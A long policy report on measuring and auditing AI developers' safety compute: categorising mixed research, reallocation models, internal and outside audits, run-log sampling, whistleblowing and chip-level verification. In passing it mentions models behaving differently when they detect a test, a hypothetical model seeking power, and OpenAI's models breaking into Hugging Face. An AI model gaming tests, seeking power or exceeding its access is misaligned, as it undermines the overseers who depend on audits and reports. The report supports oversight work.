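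Figures for a single week can be misleading even if they are all correct. Suppose the invented developer's safety teams use a steady 600,000 chip-hours a week, and all its experiments, including theirs, use 7 million. The safety teams' share is then 8.6 percent. When the final training run starts on 20,000 chips, it adds 3.4 million chip-hours a week and the share falls to 5.8 percent, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed. A company that can choose which week to publish could pick one between large runs. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a figure for every week of the year would remove the doubt.

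No one can say whether 6 percent is high or low until other developers use the same categories. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and says that comparisons between companies need a common method and independent checks. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. For now, the estimate is most useful as a baseline for Anthropic's later figures.

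### Work that serves both purposes

Much AI research makes models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed this method as a current alignment technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell.

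The Superalignment team's plan had the same difficulty. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for other AI research. The team also planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone. A better evaluator can catch bad behaviour, but it can also provide the feedback a developer needs to train a model on harder tasks.

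Small projects can also be hard to classify. Brandt trained Alder 3-S to protect the company's own software, but the model is also much better at hacking than its parent model, so its 24,576 chip-hours could be counted as either safety or capabilities work.

How the company counts work that serves both safety and capability can change the reported safety share more than a real change in its research would. Suppose that 6 of every 100 chip-hours of research go purely to safety, 10 serve both purposes, and 84 go purely to capability. The company can report 6 percent if it leaves out the mixed work, 11 percent if it counts half, and 16 percent if it counts all of it.

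Safety classifiers have a similar effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a developer might publish, in which research that improves capability takes 64 percent of all compute, research without capability benefits takes 4 percent, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4 percent. Research without capability benefits is then 5.9 percent of research compute. If the developer counted the classifiers as part of that research, the share would rise to 11.1 percent.

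Dean and Larsen want to limit capability research, so they count any work with a capability benefit as capability research even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability research than too little. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it, and that reasonable experts would apply in mostly the same way. They point out that counting everything a company does as capability work would meet both requirements but leave the company no room to do more safety research.

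A strict rule, which counts only pure safety work as safety, suits a limit on capability research because a company gains little by relabelling. It works less well for a pledge to fund safety, because managers with a 20 percent target have a reason to drop research that would also improve the product, even when it is the best safety research available. Separate figures for safety-only work, capability-only work and work that serves both would be more useful than a single figure. Readers could then apply whichever rule suits their purpose and see when a project moved from one category to another.

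Someone has to decide whether each project counts as safety work. Sorting by team is quick, but it counts an evaluator lent to a product launch as safety staff. Sorting by stated purpose depends on what researchers write, and they will learn which wording gets a project counted as safety work. Sorting by likely effect is closest to what people want to know, but it requires predicting what others will do with the results. A company could start with the purpose listed in the project register and ask a second person to judge the likely effect of only the largest projects, since small ones hardly change the total.

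To let outsiders judge the sorting, Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability column, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability column were misplaced, the chance that the sample would include at least one misplaced project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If only 2 percent were misplaced, the chance would be 45 percent. A reader would also have to recognise the mistake from a short description written by the company.

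### Taking compute from customers or from research

A company that gives safety more compute has to take it from something else. Gan uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, to see which reduces risk more for the same loss of service to customers.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it to about 71 percent of its former pace. The period lengthens to only about 22 months, because the growth in compute makes up for part of the cut.

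Half of what a company learns about safety in the model needs no dedicated compute, since staff learn from using and studying their models anyway. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share of resources that goes to safety work from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. What the company learns reduces the danger from then on, so learning it earlier is worth more.

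The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan takes its probability, 75 percent if nobody changes course, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Because that figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, Gan also runs the model with 25 percent. An imagined regulator tries to minimize the probability within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of AI progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

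If the extra compute comes out of customers' share at a constant rate, that share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and safety's rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. By the formula above, nearly tripling safety's compute speeds up learning by about 36 percent. The results are better if safety gets more of the extra compute early on, and the probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. In both cases, the total hazard over the period falls by about half.

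Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it delays both better models for customers and the day when capability research is finished and its chips are free for other uses. The answer therefore depends on how those chips are then used.

If customers can use all the extra chips at once, a delay loses them a lot of service. Taking compute from customers reduces hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service they lose, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research, so customers are the better source. If customers can't use the extra chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111, which makes it the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of the compute.

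Research is also the better source, whatever happens to the chips afterwards, if the regulator lets customers lose up to 34.5 percent of services instead of 11.5 percent, because each further cut hurts them more. The same is true if research starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, which would make capability research the better source at Anthropic.

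This last step is less certain than the rest. Spending on things other than serving paying customers includes safety research, idle chips and staff use of models, so capability research's share must be somewhat less than 73 percent. Elsewhere, Gan puts the upper limit on the share spent serving paying customers at 27 to 38 percent, and at 38 percent only 62 percent would be left for everything else.

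The model also leaves out most of what makes such decisions hard inside a company. It has one developer with no aims of its own, and the regulator can see and enforce every allocation. Competition is represented only by the 12-month limit on delay. In the main version, the danger ends when the period ends, and knowledge about safety never goes out of date. The model is therefore a poor guide to the actual probability of a catastrophe, but it is useful for showing which facts the choice depends on.

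The model assumes that how much safety researchers learn depends on their share of the compute, not on their number of chips. If that is roughly true, perhaps because larger models take more compute to study, a pledge of a fixed amount of compute loses value every year. If researchers can instead learn as much as before from the same number of chips, the falling percentages in the table above matter less.

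Gan also finds that safety compute does more good early, which counts against reading a pledge as allowing a developer to leave most of it to the last year. Another of Gan's results is that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. Anyone who has to set a share in advance therefore has a reason to sort out the mixed projects first.

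### Whether compute is the right measure

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent in one week of 2026 is less than a fifth of that, but it is a share of compute, while a budget also includes salaries. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers, and safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 25 percent of the researchers. Safety would then get $61 million of the $700 million budget, or 8.7 percent. Both the compute share and the budget share would be far below the share of researchers working on safety.

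Compute may be the wrong measure of safety work. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does, so its share of compute doesn't directly reflect the overall effort. Reading records of what a model did, designing a test or finding a flaw in a training plan takes skilled people and access to the model, but few chips. A team of 25 with 20 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster would have 800 chips per person, which might be more than it could use well. By this argument, a company could keep a generous compute pledge and still ignore what its safety researchers found.

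A safety team's influence inside a company can matter more than its formal share of compute, which offers little protection if the team depends on one person to secure it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of OpenAI's Superalignment team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

The argument is right about much of today's safety work, but the compute figure is still useful. The Superalignment team's co-leader said the team was short of chips, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Compute is also harder to exaggerate than staff time, because every chip-hour is billed. It may become a better measure as AI agents, which run on compute, take over more research.

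A few records that are easy to keep can cover what the compute figure leaves out. The company can count the weeks people spend on safety projects, as it should for any other project. It can record how many days safety researchers wait to run a new model after a product team first uses it. It can also publish how many of the safety researchers' requests for chips it refused. A safety team with 6 percent of the compute, early access to every model and few refusals is probably better off than one with 15 percent that gets each model a month after everyone else.

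## Internal audit, staff reports and the board

The people who approve models, reconcile chip-hours and decide what counts as safety research all work under the chief executive. Even if they are careful and honest, they have to report problems to managers who might prefer not to hear about them, and the board mostly learns what those managers choose to tell it. An internal audit team avoids this by testing the company's controls and reporting to the board.

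### Three lines of responsibility

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and described in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024). The teams that make and sell the products are responsible for the risks they create. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support, monitor and challenge those teams. Internal auditors do neither job, and report to the board on how well the other two groups do theirs.

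For Alder 3-S, Brandt and Brandt's manager own the model's risks. The safety reviewer who limited its users and the checker who traced the missing chip-hours are specialists. An internal auditor would sample their work rather than repeat it, checking whether the reviewer had seen the test results before signing a few of the approvals and whether a few of the checker's explanations are correct.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" to mean any test that a company runs on its own models, and every developer runs such tests. Company directors use the term more narrowly, to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior managers and usually reports to the board's audit committee.

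### The argument for an audit team, and its limits

Schuett argues that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how much to trust that estimate, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

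Schuett thinks auditors would find much to question in safety tests. A developer may never have tested for a particular ability, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The people who test a model are often the people who built it and want to release it. And since most tests examine only behaviour, a model could pass by behaving well just for the test. Auditors can't solve this last problem, but they can tell the board whether the company has allowed for it. They can also sit in on meetings and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only complete the required steps, as they may be tempted to do when the alternative is an expensive pause.

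Schuett treats the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a cautionary example, but concedes that it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed anything. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust. An audit report might not have repaired that, but an auditor could have told the directors how many of the GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had actually approved.

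Schuett also concedes three limits. First, audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Second, senior managers can find informal ways to influence a team that is formally independent. Third, the quality of an audit depends on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests hiring people from both fields and training them in the other subject, and using outside auditors as a check on managers' influence.

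Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. None of these studies is about AI developers, and the associations may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit team that covers safety. Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at any of them, but noted that companies may keep such arrangements private or call them something else. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' organisational controls or their compliance with safety frameworks. Alphabet and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal auditors, but those auditors may not examine how AI models get approved. Anthropic has a team explicitly assigned to demonstrate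 ways the company's alignment methods could fail, and that team reviewed its pilot report on sabotage risk. This work resembles internal audit but covers a much narrower set of questions.

### What to audit, and how often

Gomez and colleagues divide possible audit work into three levels. Auditors can examine models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate. They can examine the systems around the models, such as access controls, logs and incident response. Or they can examine governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether the board learns of them. The paper compares the levels by cost, how much they interfere with product launches and how quickly the findings go out of date.

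| Level | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fast | High | High |
| Systems | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the reasons for them are sensible. A new way of getting round a model's safeguards can make last month's audit of them worthless, whereas companies seldom change who may approve a release. Governance audits are cheap, but an auditor who reads only a company's policies can miss failures in practice. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written incident policies but had failed to fix known flaws in its software.

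Auditing the project register and run log is mostly systems work, with some governance work on the approvals. It is a good first assignment for a new team because much of it needs only ordinary IT auditing skills. The audit won't show how dangerous an unrecorded model is, so the auditors have to report any they find to the people who test models.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own staff know how the work is done in practice and can read sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over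 time. Monzo, a British online bank, went from fully outsourced auditing to a shared arrangement and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

In-house auditors who come from the company's own technical teams need a cooling-off period before they audit work they helped design. For example, an engineer who built the register in March shouldn't audit it in June.

The auditors also have to decide how often to revise their plan and how often to visit each area. The IIA's standards require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Revising the plan takes few resources, mainly the head of audit's time, and the industry can change a lot in three months. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still directing its model closely, but by November it was reporting a state-sponsored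 campaign in which AI did most of the work.

Visits take more of the audited teams' time, because staff have to find documents and sit through interviews. Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three. After an incident, a rapid review can give the board a more limited answer in six to eight weeks. Software can also check some controls continuously, and resource records suit this well. A program can check every night for jobs that saved a new model without creating a register entry, which leaves people free to audit a sample each quarter.

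Someone then has to check the program. For example, the auditors can occasionally run a harmless unregistered job to see whether the alarm goes off.

### What auditors need to see

In principle, internal auditors can see anything they need, but at an AI developer an auditor's laptop could become the easiest route to a model's files. Gomez and colleagues sort the material into four types of broadly increasing sensitivity:

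- structural: organisation charts, policies and board minutes
- procedural: instructions and system documentation
- operational: interviews, incident records and internal messages
- technical: model files, detailed logs and test results

An auditor who sees only the first two can judge whether a rule is well designed, but not whether anyone follows it. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Professional standards therefore distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance. If a company withholds evidence, its auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

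Reviewers sometimes need only limited access. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used documents to review OpenAI's method for testing the model gpt-oss-120b, without handling the model. Similarly, auditors of resource records need the run log, the storage lists, the approvals and each model's fingerprint, but they can match fingerprints without opening a model file.

### Testing the records in both directions

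Auditors need to look for evidence that a register's entries are true. They also need to start with things that happened and check that they were recorded, because a register can be accurate in every line and still omit an important model.

| Start from | Look for | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A job in the run log | A register entry that describes it | Unrecorded work |
| A machine on the cloud bill, at a random hour | A job in the run log | Work outside the scheduler |
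| A model file on a disk | An entry with the same fingerprint | Forgotten or private copies |
| A register entry | The jobs, approvals and tests it lists | False or empty records |

Suppose the invented developer's run log lists 20,000 research jobs in a quarter, totaling 123 million chip-hours. The largest 150 jobs used at least 100,000 chip-hours each and 95 million in all, while the other 19,850 used 28 million. If the auditors picked jobs at random, they would spend nearly all their time on small experiments.

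It is better to pick chip-hours. The auditors imagine all 123 million in a single line, job after job, choose a random starting point within the first 100,000, and then take every 100,000th chip-hour. Each chip-hour leads to a job, so

chance of selecting a job = its chip-hours ÷ 100,000, up to a maximum of 1

The sample includes all 150 large jobs and about 280 smaller ones. A job the size of Brandt's weekend run, at 24,576 chip-hours, has about a 25 percent chance of selection. Someone who did one such run every quarter for a year would have about a 68 percent chance of having at least one selected. If the auditors had ignored size and drawn the same number of jobs, each run's chance would be about 2 percent.

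Small jobs can still matter, so the auditors should add some that the formula would probably miss, such as jobs that started from a dangerous parent model, jobs launched by AI agents, and any job from a restricted project.

If a job can't get chips without a project number, almost every job will have one, so auditors must check whether it is the right one. They check that the project was open when the job ran and that the user belonged to it. They also compare the code and data with the stated purpose. If the job saved a model, they look for an entry with that model's fingerprint.

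Suppose 7 of the 280 smaller jobs fail. Each selection stands for 100,000 chip-hours, so the best estimate is 700,000 chip-hours of badly recorded work. With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1.3 million. If the company tolerates 1 million, the auditors should draw more jobs before they tell the board that the problem is within limits.

The auditors also work in the other direction, from registered models back to the records behind them. Of the 1,000 models the company registered in the quarter, ten had a full review, 90 had a short one, and 900 passed an automatic test. The auditors could take all ten from the first group, 30 from the second and 60 from the third. For each model, they look for the job that produced it, an approval recorded from the approver's own account, and an evaluation job behind every test result. They also compare the approval date with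 the date of first use in the server log.

Internal auditors could catch an entry marked "passed" for a test nobody ran, or a model that staff used for a week before anyone approved it. They could also look into a project with a budget of 50,000 chip-hours and no recorded jobs, since the team may have dropped the idea or done the work under another project's number.

A random sample with no errors is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If auditors find no errors in n random entries, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Sixty correct entries are therefore consistent with an error rate of 5 percent, or 45 false entries out of 900. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the auditors would need to check 300 entries and find no errors.

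The whole exercise takes about 440 hours, or 55 working days, at 20 minutes a job and three hours an entry. That is less than the 80 to 100 days that the illustrative audit plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allows for each audit.

The auditors should draw the sample themselves, from the protected copy of the log, after the quarter has ended. If a team supplies the list of jobs, it can leave some out, and if it knows the sample in advance, it can tidy up the entries.

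Even then, the test only compares records with other records. A group that registers a speech model and gets approval for it, but trains something else, could pass in both directions if its code and data look plausible. For a few high-risk projects, someone therefore has to run the model and see what it does.

### A written finding

Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding with six parts: a risk rating, the finding, its impact, a recommendation, the managers' response and an owner. In their example, the company's ordinary deletion schedule had destroyed records of conversations before investigators could use them. A finding about Alder 3-S might look like this:

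| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | The entry for M-0349 allows three users. Eleven accounts ran the model between 20 May and 3 June. Nobody had approved staff use. |
| Impact | Eight people without permission used a model skilled at finding security flaws before its full tests were complete. |
| Recommendation | Make the server refuse anyone who is not on the register's list of users. |
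| Managers' response | Agreed. Access removed on 10 June. Server change due by 31 July. |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |

The finding should also state the cause. Perhaps Brandt sent colleagues a link, and the server checked only that they were employees. Otherwise, managers may reprimand Brandt without fixing the server. In August, the auditors should try to run the model from an unlisted account, and close the finding only if the server blocks the attempt.

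### Reporting to the board

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must define and document who assesses whether its risk management is adequate, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The company can use internal auditors, outsiders or both for the assessment.

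Commitment 8 also asks signatories to give the people responsible for these risks adequate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. An auditor can check whether safety teams have adequate compute by comparing their quotas and refused requests with the run log.

For the reporting line to work, the board's committee should appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and meet them without executives present. This takes some care at Anthropic, because an audit report that went to the board's chair first would go to a senior manager. According to the company's share-sale filing, Daniela Amodei is both chair and president, and Dario Amodei is both a director and chief executive.

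Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models. Audits of model records could naturally go to this committee. Sharma argues that boards need to settle, before a crisis, who can pause a launch, whether the company can afford the pause, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. On pausing launches, Sharma wants any override to be recorded before the release, with the reasons and the name of the person who made it. An auditor can check this by comparing the date of the record with the date of the release.

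Sharma suggests that the finance chief estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The company would still have to pay most of its compute bill during a delay, and Anthropic's bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Existing products would keep earning money, so the loss would be much smaller than the compute bill, but directors who haven't seen an estimate may be too alarmed to agree to any delay.

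Outside shareholders are unlikely to make up for a board's failure. Sharma explains that to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, they would need to hold at least 10 percent of a defined class of votes for a full year and throughout the lawsuit. The directors therefore need good information of their own.

### What financial controls cover

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from its IPO and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors get some legal protection against false accounts, but this is not a check on the company's models.

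Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. Managers must also assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside accounting firm gives its own opinion. A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to start these assessments. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first would cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. Smaller newly listed companies can delay the outside opinion for longer as "emerging growth companies", but Anthropic did not tick the box for that status on its filing.

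The law also requires an audit committee of independent directors. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors, but not from this one. Nasdaq does not require companies to have an internal audit function, though the New York Stock Exchange does. Anthropic will probably need people to test its financial controls anyway, and it could extend their work to the register and the run log.

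A clean financial audit reveals little about which models exist, mainly because accountants look for errors large enough to mislead investors. To set that size, they often start from half a percent to one percent of revenue. Half a percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $81 million, enough to buy 41 million chip-hours at $2 each, or nearly six training runs at the EU's threshold. The weekend run behind Alder 3-S would have cost about $49,000.

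The accountants also check different things, namely whether the company received the compute it paid for and recorded the cost under the right heading. They can check both without learning what anyone trained. Their work has some useful overlap with internal audit, because investors care how much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers. If a company uses the run log to split its compute bill between the two, the accountants may test who can alter that log, and internal auditors can reuse the result.

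Anthropic is fairly frank in the filing about the limits of its safety controls. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, picks out three warnings: its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, its monitoring does not cover all deployments, and it may lose visibility over its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the third warning does not prove that Anthropic has lost track of its processes. The second is more concrete, and an auditor could start by requesting a list of the unmonitored deployments.

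Gadinis thinks that Anthropic sets rules and explains its decisions well, but that its monitoring still leaves it vulnerable. In the corporate scandals Gadinis lists, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did.

### When staff report a problem

An employee may know about an unrecorded model months before an auditor's sample includes it. OpenAI's directors learned of the disputed test in India only by chance, and a reporting channel should make such discoveries less dependent on luck.

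Most staff will take a concern to their manager first, which is fine unless the manager is the problem. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Schuett proposes that the engineer could go to internal audit. The auditors don't answer to the research lead, and because they work for the company, the engineer can show them confidential evidence without leaking it. They can then take the case to the board. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors. It would fail if senior managers controlled the audit team, so staff need a second route, such as a named independent director.

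Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures for staff to report concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, would be protected from retaliation, and could take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs staff to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation. OpenAI also runs an anonymous hotline.

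Anthropic's main channel for staff reports goes to an officer who helps decide whether to deploy models. The officer will understand a report quickly but may have approved the decision being reported. Employees can take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board, but they may not know that the officer was involved. Sending a copy of every report to the head of internal audit would solve this.

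The EU Code's Commitment 8 also covers retaliation. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not punishing those who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. Some laws also protect such reports, but someone who complains about a missing register entry may not be sure that any law applies.

A ban on retaliation is hard to enforce because companies seldom retaliate by firing someone. An engineer who complains may get a poor rating or lose access to the cluster, and at a company short of chips, a smaller compute quota can end a project. Internal auditors could compare the pay, rating and compute of each person who reports a concern with those of close colleagues for a year after the report. The run log and the record of refused requests already contain the compute figures.

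Anonymity also protects people less than it seems to in a small team. Only Brandt and two testers are supposed to use Alder 3-S, so if someone reports that other people are running it, Brandt will have a short list of suspects. If an auditor asks about the model the next day, the list gets even shorter. If auditors routinely examine several restricted projects every quarter, they can add Alder 3-S to the next batch, and nobody on the team can tell whether it was chosen because of a colleague's report or as part of the sample. When a case is too urgent to wait, the auditors can still obscure the reason for their visit by opening two or three other projects on the same day.

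## Outside audits and published compute figures

Internal auditors report to the board, so people outside the company rarely see what they find. If a developer announces that 8 percent of its research compute went to safety, readers can't check the figure because the logs behind it are secret. Employees know more than any outsider, but their statements aren't very credible when their employer benefits from them.

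An independent auditor who has seen a developer's records can vouch for its published compute figures. The auditor can compare the figures with suppliers' bills, repeat some of the developer's tests, and check that the model tested is the one customers get. An auditor who reviews several developers can also tell whether they count safety work in the same way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an internal audit team can't replace an outside auditor, because it depends too much on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. But the point about independence is standard in financial auditing.

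Outsiders can vouch only for what the company lets them see. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

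### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much a particular audit proves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models and training runs |
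| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Part of the inner workings of key systems, compute allocation records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, test results picked because they look good | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full, detailed logs and compute accounts, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
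| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by mid-year with some investment. They were much less sure about level 3, which they thought possible by early 2027, and level 4, which they thought possible in late 2027 at the earliest.

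An auditor at level 2 sees records of how the company allocates compute, but can still miss an undisclosed training run because the auditor checks samples and assumes that the company isn't lying. At the invented developer, such an auditor could confirm every project in the sample without learning about the 4,096 chips doing unrecorded work. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust companies' claims about compute.

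The levels they recommend today are therefore too weak to catch an unrecorded model at a company that wants to hide it. The company could easily improve on this by giving level 2 auditors its full quarterly reconciliation and its suppliers' bills. This would expose large gaps that the company had overlooked or hoped nobody would ask about, though it wouldn't stop a determined fraud.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when any of those conditions changes.

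### How the compute disclosures would work

Dean and Larsen propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor check the figures. They call these reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July resembles such a report, but no outsider had verified it.

The company first logs every workload, measured in chip-hours, in one database. For a research job, the entry lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. It also links the job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. For a customer's request, the entry lists the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the text is later used in training. A good run log already has most of this information, though few would record whether a request's text is later used in training.

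Next, the company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100. Suppose it uses 10 million hours on H100s and 4 million on newer chips that each count as 2.5 H100s. The total is 20 million H100-hours. If safety teams use 2 million of the H100 hours, their share is 10 percent. If the company rated the newer chips at 1.5 H100s, the total would fall to 16 million and the safety share would rise to 12.5 percent without any change in the work. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

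The company then uses AI software and people to sort the work into categories. One category, idle compute, covers spare machines on standby, downtime and new equipment that isn't yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of the compute is idle and 19 percent goes to serving customers. A further 2 percent goes to customer requests whose results the company later uses for training. Dean and Larsen count this 2 percent as capability research, raising that category from 64 to 66 percent, because otherwise a company could produce training data and classify the work as customer service.

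One proposal is to publish compute totals every two weeks, which would make it hard to pick a flattering period. Each report would explain the method, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error.

Finally, the auditor checks the report against the records. The auditor could use the same tests as an internal audit team, tracing log entries to projects and bills to log entries, but would choose the samples without the company's help. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a company could have capability research done on compute outside its accounts or classify that research as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does neither. An executive who might overlook a vague total would have to think carefully before signing such a statement.

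### How much a 6 percent error would matter

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI research, because companies would then have much more reason to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, though this figure is an estimate and doesn't come from a trial. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident" in any given detail.

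The 6 percent has to cover all errors combined. Suppose it means 6 percent of all compute. In the example, 27 percent of compute goes to customers, misuse classifiers and research without capability benefits. If a tenth of that were really capability research, the error would be 2.7 percentage points. If a fifth of the supposedly idle chips were in use, that would add 1.4 points. Only 1.9 points would be left for chips the auditor didn't know about.

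The estimate depends on a nearly complete list of chips, logs that staff can't alter, and agreement about what counts as capability research. The list of chips is probably the easiest to check, because chip makers, cloud providers and power companies have their own records. Agreement is the hardest to reach, because an auditor with a perfect log can still disagree with the company about the purpose of an experiment.

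Even if the estimate is right, the figures would be accurate enough only for large categories. A reader could be confident that capability research took between 60 and 72 percent of the compute, but research without capability benefits takes only 4 percent in the example, which is less than the possible error. To verify a promise about safety research, the auditor would have to check that category much more closely than the rest.

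A 6 percent error also leaves room for a hidden model, since it is as large as the invented developer's unattributed compute.

Auditors could rely less on the company's logs if they measured its chips directly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that a chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one (inference). Kimpson fitted a detector to the idle and inference recordings only, then tested it on training disguised in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. When training alternated with ordinary inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within about three seconds.

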